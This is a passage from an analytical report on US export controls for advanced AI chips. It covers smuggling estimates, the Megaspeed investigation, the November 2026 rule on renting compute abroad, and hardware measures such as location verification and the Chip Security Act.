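The final range is so wide because the detection rate is uncertain. Epoch AI uses a median rate of 25% and an interval from 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 190,000, a rate of 25% would imply 600,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million.

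Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and expects the rate to be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. Tax authorities can usually demand records from the people they investigate, whereas chip smuggling crosses several borders, so the rate may be lower. But AI servers are expensive, have serial numbers and come from few makers, which may make smuggling easier to detect.

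The resale model estimates smuggling from sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise for customers. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. The model allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the H20 ban increased demand, and adds chips that companies smuggled in without a dealer.

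The diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents (180,000 to 1.6 million), and the resale model gives 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch AI averaged simulated results from both, which narrowed the range. This is justified only if the two models' errors are largely unrelated. Both models use some of the same press reports and may count some of the same chips, so the published range is probably too narrow.

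Two earlier estimates of smuggling were lower. One is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and covers 2024. The other is from ChinaTalk and covers 2025. The table gives the medians, which Epoch AI converted to H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Period | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
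| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

ChinaTalk's total is larger than the sum of the rows above it because ChinaTalk counted each of the roughly 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as an H100, while CNAS assumed that about a third were weaker A100s. Epoch AI's totals are higher partly because it assumed that smugglers moved more of the newest chips, such as Nvidia's B200.

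The similarity of the estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's method and several of its numbers. A single case can also shift any of the estimates. The Supermicro indictment, for example, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed shows how long it can take to act on a suspicion. Official statements, as reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, establish the following:

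- In 2024, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into the company.
- In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed.
- In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June.
- On 24 June 2025, BIS agents carried out a check at Megaspeed. Singapore learned only then that the United States was interested in the company.
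- In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that a former chief executive had committed offences connected with possibly false declarations. Their investigation of the company and six other people continued.
- On 17 November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a joint statement, which announced no charges.

On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The listed companies now need a licence for any item subject to US export controls, and officials will normally refuse it, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security can list a company without proof of a crime if the company poses "a significant risk" of involvement in activities contrary to US national security or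 foreign policy. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary is also on the list, says the subsidiary has never diverted restricted chips.

Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, expects the listing to have little effect. Commerce left out a designation that extends such listings to foreign-made goods, he objects, and TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. The article counters that a separate rule covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the listing should still block them. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing.

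The investigation also depended on other governments. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors have to show that someone broke Singaporean law, for example by lying about where servers were going. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else. A minister had already said of a related case that "we have no visibility beyond our borders" (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*). Singapore asked the US authorities several times to help it get information from Supermicro, and says it has received little.

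Singapore has nevertheless brought charges in other cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) describes new fraud and money laundering charges filed in July 2026 against people connected with companies that bought servers. These charges are also unproven.

### Enforcement capacity and deterrence

BIS has few people to check where chips end up. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it had only 11 export control officers carrying out checks abroad. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that the agency had about $191 million in funding and collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in the 2025 fiscal year. Enforcement may therefore bring in more money than it costs, but the amounts are small compared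 with the trade. If Company-1 had resold all its servers at one and a half times their cost, the markup would have been $1.25 billion.

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a would-be offender compares the gain from a crime with the expected punishment. If C is what a smuggler pays for chips, R what he resells them for, F the fine and p the chance of having to pay it, smuggling stops paying when

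pF > R − C, or p > (R − C) / F

Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, suggested at the same hearing that penalties could start at four times the value of the transaction. With a resale price of 1.5 times cost and a fine of four times cost, the threshold is 0.5/4, or 12.5%. The table shows how the threshold changes.

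| Resale price | Fine | Smuggling stops paying when the chance of punishment exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × cost | 4 × cost | 12.5% |
| 2 × cost | 4 × cost | 25% |
| 1.5 × cost | 2 × cost | 25% |
| 2 × cost | 2 × cost | 50% |

If the controls make chips scarcer in China and the resale price rises, a fine that once deterred smugglers may no longer do so. The calculation assumes that the smuggler keeps the proceeds. If the authorities always seize the chips before he is paid, he loses the resale price as well, and the threshold in the first row falls to 0.5/5.5, or about 9%. The prospect of prison lowers the threshold further. Yuan, for example, faces up to 20 years if convicted.

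Epoch AI counts smuggling as detected when a journalist reports it or when chips appear to be missing, even if no one is fined. At its median detection rate of 25%, half of all detected smuggling would have to end in a full fine for the chance of punishment to reach 12.5%, the threshold at which a fine of this size would deter smugglers.

That is unlikely at present. Chang remains out of the US court's reach, and none of the six people whom Singapore is still investigating over Megaspeed has been in the country since the investigation began. Punishment also comes late. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and Sun's sentencing is scheduled for September 2027. A smuggler who discounts the future by 10% a year would treat a fine due in three years as about a quarter smaller, which raises the threshold from 12.5% to almost 17%. The smuggler may also be unable to pay, since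 four times $2.5 billion is $10 billion, far more than a shell company is likely to own. But a smuggler who makes many shipments runs a greater risk than the rate for a single shipment, because one arrest can expose all of them.

The US government says it has become more active. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* quotes a joint statement that six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration have produced 17 defendants. The Commerce Department also claims that penalties have risen 18-fold compared with the previous administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. That figure covers all export control cases, and a few settlements can make up most of it. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million,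 so the rise is weak evidence of the risk that a chip smuggler faces.

Sometimes the government also decides that punishment would do it too much harm. A Reuters report, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), says that the administration held off on blacklisting more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In such cases the government's threats fail Thompson's test of credibility.

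### What leaky controls still achieve

Supporters of the controls can argue that even if many chips get through, smuggling is a poor substitute for buying openly. Smugglers charge more, and a buyer who pays double the normal price gets half as many chips for the same money. In the two cases where Epoch AI lists both prices, brokers added about 28% and 106%, and the lower premium is a modest burden for a large technology company.

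Supply is also irregular. One dealer told the New York Times that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while training an advanced model takes tens of thousands. Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk is unsure how easily other engineers could repair them. However, the alleged Supermicro shipments weaken the argument that smuggling is too small in scale to support advanced training. Epoch AI estimates that they involved about 80,000 chips, many of them B200s. That would be enough for several large training clusters if most of the chips reached the same few buyers.

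Epoch AI compares its median estimate of smuggled compute with the compute that xAI, a leading US developer, had at the end of 2025. That amount is useful to China, which has many AI developers, but it is far less than the large US companies can buy openly. Export controls can therefore still slow Chinese developers down despite this much smuggling, if legal imports, rented chips and domestic production don't make up the difference.

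Smuggling appears to have grown, however. By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the chips became more powerful, while their number rose by about two-thirds. World sales of AI compute grew about 2.5-fold a year over the same period. The uncertainty intervals are too wide to show that smugglers took a larger share of the market, but the medians give no sign that enforcement was reducing their share. Investigators have broken up several large networks since then, and looser rules for legal sales may have reduced demand for smuggled chips, so the trend could have changed in 2026.

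## Renting restricted chips in third countries

For years, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could rent time on the same chip in Singapore or Malaysia. The chip stayed in a data centre there, and the customer ran its programs on it over the internet. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule against large rentals of this kind. The rule requires chip sellers and data-centre operators to find out who is using the chips.

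### Why a rule on shipping did not cover renting

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out processing time hands over none of these. BIS took this view of cloud computing in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

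The October 2023 rule also required a licence for chips going to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not expressly specify whether a chip that a Malaysian company owned and rented to a Chinese one was "for" the Chinese company.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now maintains the 2023 rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the total compute. BIS advises companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. BIS's claim about the rule is hard to accept because, as WilmerHale notes, the agency had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. Even on BIS's reading, a Chinese company could rent 40% of an enormous data centre without a licence but would need one for 60% of a small data centre.

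### How much Chinese companies have rented

In the early 2020s, Southeast Asian countries began to import far more advanced chips than the size of their economies would suggest. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to data centres built to serve customers in China, though it says smugglers probably took some of the chips. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the companies that the region's data centres could lawfully serve before the new US rule.

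Rental contracts are private, so public figures measure the trade only indirectly, and some are misleading. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but users in Singapore had only 1% of the chips, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries.

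Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. This total includes data centres for Western companies. Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that Western companies dominate large-scale cloud computing in Malaysia and mostly use the capacity themselves. He has a reason to play down the Chinese share, but the investment total can't disprove his claim.

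The size of one operator, Megaspeed, gives a rough sense of what was possible. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. If each matched an H100, that was more than 100 times the amount that now triggers a licence requirement. The count doesn't show who used the chips. Epoch AI's estimate of China's compute leaves out rentals abroad, so Chinese developers have more compute than it suggests, though how much more is unknown.

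### From the AI Diffusion Rule to a year and a half without limits

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control where chips accumulated by publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). As Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains, the rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy without limit, while BIS would normally refuse licences for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the allocation equalled about 50,000 H100s. A country could get up to twice as much by making security commitments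 to the United States.

The caps would have limited renting indirectly, by reducing the number of chips available for Chinese companies to rent in countries such as Malaysia. The rule still allowed smaller purchases. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Approved operators could also build abroad, but those with the widest permission had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

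The same rule was the first to control model weights. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, exporters needed a licence for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless an exception applied. The control did not cover open-weight models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS never enforced it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes the warnings that BIS issued instead. BIS told chip sellers to be suspicious if a cloud company was training models for a Chinese customer, because the models might have military-intelligence uses or help to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also warned that a foreign company that trained such models could end up on the Entity List. Chinese tenants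 could still rent chips for ordinary commercial training, and the caps on their host countries were gone.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Legally, BIS still controls the chips rather than the service. If an operator starts using its chips for a prohibited customer, BIS treats this as a transfer within the country, even though the chips do not move. An operator in Malaysia that bought its chips lawfully may therefore need a US licence before it accepts a large Chinese customer.

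The rule applies to "restricted companies", meaning those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Its main requirements work as follows:

1. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies.
2. Compute at linked data centres counts together. Sites are linked if a network lets them share resources and workloads as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between its buildings.
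3. The supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them directly or indirectly. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or provides models for a restricted company.
4. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.
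5. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whatever their use. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.
6. Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

The last deadline falls on 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the operator must have the licence by then, so applying isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume" in this provision or specify what happens if BIS hasn't decided in time. BIS will consider applications case by case.

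The rule exempts systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as an online shop's recommendations. However, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's preamble gives operators serving such systems only 90 days before they need a licence, which may contradict the exemption.

BIS also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on model weights. A restricted company that trains a model on rented chips can therefore take the weights home without facing that control, and ending the rental won't get them back.

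The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because their chips are not exported. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* lists this among the loopholes analysts have found. US companies' data centres abroad are exempt only from the licence requirement for the five countries, and they still need a licence to serve large restricted customers.

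### How much compute the threshold allows

National Law Review calculates that a customer crosses the threshold with 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Four racks of B300s are enough. To see what a tenant could train just below this limit, divide 12 million TPP by 16, the number of bits in a common training format. The result is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of their peak speed. In 90 days, with 86,400 seconds in each, they perform

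0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for two US models, and with the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights.

| Amount of training compute | Operations | Share supplied in 90 days | Time needed at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 1/9 | 2.2 years |
| Weight control in the Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ | about 1/43 | 10.6 years |
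| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1/214 | 53 years |

OpenAI and xAI have not published exact figures, and the result depends on the assumptions. If the tenant uses 8-bit numbers and still reaches 40% of peak speed, the chips do twice as much work, but a tenant who stays below the threshold would still need about 26 years to match the compute behind Grok 4. But the tenant could do more with better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, so a few months of unlicensed rental might be enough to train a model of that class.

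A company can also rent from several operators. Ten unconnected data centres could each supply 700 H100s, and the tenant would have 7,000 without crossing the threshold at any of them. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model across them, but the tenant could easily divide smaller experiments or users' requests among them.

Lawyers disagree about whether a data centre operator must add unrelated customers together when applying the threshold. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at one site. Together they use 14.2 million TPP, but each uses only 4.7 million. Katten applies the threshold to each company or corporate group, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the question unclear. If the operator must add them together, a data centre with many small Chinese customers also needs a licence.

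### What a regulator can see of a remote tenant

An inspector looking for smuggled chips can count the chips in a building and check their serial numbers. These checks don't catch misuse through rentals, because the chips are at the location listed in the paperwork. Even if the chips reported their location, that wouldn't show who was using them. BIS has few officers abroad, so it depends on records that sellers and operators collect.

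Ownership is easier to check, because companies have registration documents and shareholders. But an operator must still find out whether a customer in Singapore is a shell company for a Chinese parent, and its existing contracts may not give it the right to ask. Katten advises operators to add contract terms that ban use or resale by restricted companies and allow audits. It also recommends tracking how much compute each corporate group uses across linked sites.

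Under the presumption against silent operators, a seller can no longer skip the questions and then say that it knew of no prohibited customer, because a missing answer now counts against it. False answers are a greater problem. A tenant could lie about its owners, just as the buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly lied about who would use the servers.

A customer's purpose is harder to establish than its ownership. An AI company that hosts its own model can examine every request it receives. A company that rents out whole servers can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it usually doesn't need to look at the customer's programs or data, and encryption may prevent it from doing so. Recommendation systems and chatbots can run on the same chips, so the exemption for recommendations depends heavily on what the customer declares. The rental company may also be unable to tell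 whether a Singaporean start-up will later supply its model to a Chinese company.

Rentals have some advantages over smuggling for the regulator. Smuggled chips stay in China after a conviction, whereas an operator can cut off a tenant the same day. The operator also has buildings, lenders and a need for more chips, so it can't disappear as easily as a shell company and has more to lose from a US blacklisting. The threat of punishment should therefore deter large operators more than it deters smugglers, if BIS can detect the violation.

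### Why host governments cooperate

BIS can't easily inspect foreign data centres or collect customer records without the host government's help, so it has offered rewards and made threats to get it. When BIS reviews licences for the five countries, it will consider how well each one controls exports and cooperates on enforcement, according to a separate article in National Law Review (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. The United Arab Emirates gets better treatment. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will normally approve licences for chips going there, and that approved recipients don't need a licence.

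A simple calculation shows when cooperation pays. Let c be the share of a host's data-centre income that comes from restricted customers, q the chance that tolerating them leads Washington to cut off advanced chips, and L the share of income that the host would then lose. Complying is better when

qL > c

A host that earns 20% of its income from restricted customers and would lose half its total income in a cut-off should comply if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 40%. If it would lose all its income, it should comply if it thinks the chance is above 20%. A host with few Chinese customers has little reason to take the risk. The balance would change if China offered good chips of its own or punished countries for complying.

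Singapore and Malaysia have cooperated so far. Wong said Singapore tracks how data centres there use advanced chips and can help US authorities check them. Singapore still doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round foreign laws, according to a government statement in Ang (2026), *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Malaysia has promised to tell data-centre operators not to host or serve blacklisted companies. Its trade minister also said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures could reveal unreported chips, but they would not identify remote users.

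The immediate cost looks bearable even for Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could cut the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. For comparison, the economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. CIMB's worst case assumes only six months of disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of current construction, so a permanent loss of Chinese customers could cost more.

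Investors have already become more cautious. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that lenders are reassessing Malaysian projects, some of which depend on demand from Chinese companies. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA that he expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*). He said banks will wait to provide financing if a borrower can't tell them when its chips will arrive.

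Hendrichs also expects difficulties for local telecoms companies, research institutes and governments that want to own their chips. They now need US licences, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips to the same countries without them. The exemption makes the rule easier for Washington to enforce, because it brings American companies business, but it also gives host governments a reason to resent the rule even if they don't want to help China.

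Washington's commitment to the rule is also uncertain. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The firm also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. The agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the text. The rule came out as President Trump was leaving for a summit in China, and Josh Gilbert, a market analyst, told CNA that it could serve as a bargaining chip there. A host government that expects Washington to trade the rule away has less reason to force out Chinese customers.

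## Location checks and controls built into chips

BIS tracks exported chips through paperwork, the questions sellers ask their customers, and visits by a small number of officers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the agency has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. Several proposals would move part of this work into the chips. A chip could prove roughly where it is, report how much it has computed, or stop working when its licence runs out.

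In Umbeck's terms, such controls would lower the cost of guarding a chip, so keeping control of it would be worthwhile in more cases. But they may also make the chip worth less to foreign buyers, who could then look for another supplier.

### How signal delay limits a chip's location

The most promising method, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. The check uses a landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place:

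1. During manufacture, the chipmaker gives each chip a secret digital key.
2. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how much time has passed.

No signal can outrun light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal has spent at most half that time travelling in each direction, so

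distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 km

If signals travel at 200 km per millisecond, a round trip of 8 milliseconds means the chip is within 800 km of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in China, because the nearest Chinese territory is about 1,900 km away and a round trip would take at least 19 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would allow for 1,200 km, which still rules out China.

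Real replies take longer than the minimum, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip is 300 km away, at the end of a 450 km cable, and takes 1 millisecond to sign. The reply arrives after 5.5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 550 km. Delays always make a chip look further away than it is. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network.

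Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is usually enough to identify a country but not a building. Confirming the country is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

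The check doesn't show who is using the chip, what they are using it for, or where it will be later. It locates the key, so its accuracy also depends on how well the chip protects that key. A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond. Officials would need to know how often chips normally fail before they could treat a missing response as a sign of smuggling, and someone would still have to visit the site.

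Even so, the check could save a lot of work. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with real labels. The dummies could not have signed a random number, and the missing chips would have stopped responding, or responded too slowly, soon after they left. Chip security researchers Asher Brass and Onni Aarne estimated that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is about half a percent of BIS's funding for a single year. The estimate excludes the work required of chipmakers and their customers, and the cost of following up on missing chips.

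### Registries, meters, licences and throttles

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to control AI through hardware and rates how close each is to use. The four ratings, from closest to furthest, are "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering work but no new research), "requires R&D" (plausible but without a working prototype) and "speculative".

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. Officials could use it to see which chips should respond to a location check. Few factories make these chips, so the registry would be easier to start than one for most other goods, but it would need honest reports from resellers and later owners.

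Signed usage reports would show how much computing a chip has done. The H100 already counts its operations, memory traffic and power use, but Nvidia built these counters to help engineers find faults, and a dishonest owner could interfere with them. A more secure meter would need new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

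A chip with an expiring licence needs signed permission from an authority and stops working if that permission is not renewed. In the most detailed published design, James Petrie proposes spreading up to 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each able to block an essential part of it. Each circuit has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would equal about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100 and add little to the cost of the silicon. Most of the cost would come from designing the chips and proving that they are secure, and they would then take time to replace older ones.

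Throttling slows a chip down instead of stopping it. Under a RAND proposal, a chip whose licence expired would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay, but those customers have much less reason to attack the lock than a state cut off from AI would. Other proposals would slow the links between chips so that buyers couldn't combine them into large clusters. Ansari is sceptical, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights) over ordinary internet connections between continents.

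| Mechanism | Stage in 2026 | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by signal delay | Demonstrated on H100s | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong protection against tampering |
| Chip registry | Proposed | Near-term |
| Usage reports | Basic counters in use; secure meters only proposed | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | Proposed; some of the security hardware is on sale | Requires R&D |
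| Throttling | Proposed; similar commercial product on sale | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links between chips | Proposed | Speculative |

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* is the source for the demonstration on H100s. Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than tests, and chipmakers may have made more progress in private. On this evidence, governments could soon use hardware to learn more about chips, but it will be years before they can use it to stop them.

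No chip can resist every kind of tampering by a state that has it in a laboratory. Ansari therefore argues for a lower standard, that inspectors can detect tampering afterwards, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. This would suit data centres in Malaysia, which inspectors can visit, but would do little about smuggled chips in China, where inspectors have no access.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have required "chip security mechanisms", such as periodic location checks, in advanced AI chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version 42 to 0 in March 2026, soon after the Supermicro indictment. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require tracking technology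 or remote shutdown. This version also let the Commerce Secretary waive some rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the committee's text of the Act. The text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, but periodic on-site audits would count as one. Rehman objects that operators can prepare for audits unless they are unannounced. The alleged dummy servers support this objection. Audits also take staff, so the Act would reduce enforcement costs much less if Commerce chose them over automatic checks.

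The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but the H100 demonstrations fit his account.

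By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott was the last lawmaker to give the consent they needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but at that point it had not, and its final text was not public. Eastland expects the Act to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

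### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software for customers to monitor their chips' health, power use and location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that the software was voluntary. A smuggler could therefore leave it off.

According to Nvidia's technical description, a small program on each server collects data from the chips and sends them to Nvidia. On newer chips, a signed report also confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software. The program can't change settings on the customer's machines, and Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can check this. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), citing The Register, reports that the signed data include network delay, which could support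 the kind of distance check described above.

On 30 November 2026, days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. A neocloud is a company that specialises in renting out AI chips. The software would let these companies prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations.

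The requirement would apply to a cloud company such as Megaspeed, but it may not apply to a buyer that orders servers for its own use, as Company-1 allegedly claimed to do. Nvidia would also be policing its own customers, though they may have a reason to cooperate. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, sales chief of an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained that the new US rules were time-consuming for honest customers, but said his company would gladly adopt the software if that helped it get approval for chips.

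### Back doors and the buyer's choice

The political risk became clear before Nvidia had announced any of this. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in its H20 chip. In its notice, the regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It published no technical evidence.

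Nvidia publicly denied that its chips had back doors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company as saying, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The regulator may have had other motives for raising the alarm, since China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But American proposals had given it an argument that Nvidia could not easily disprove.

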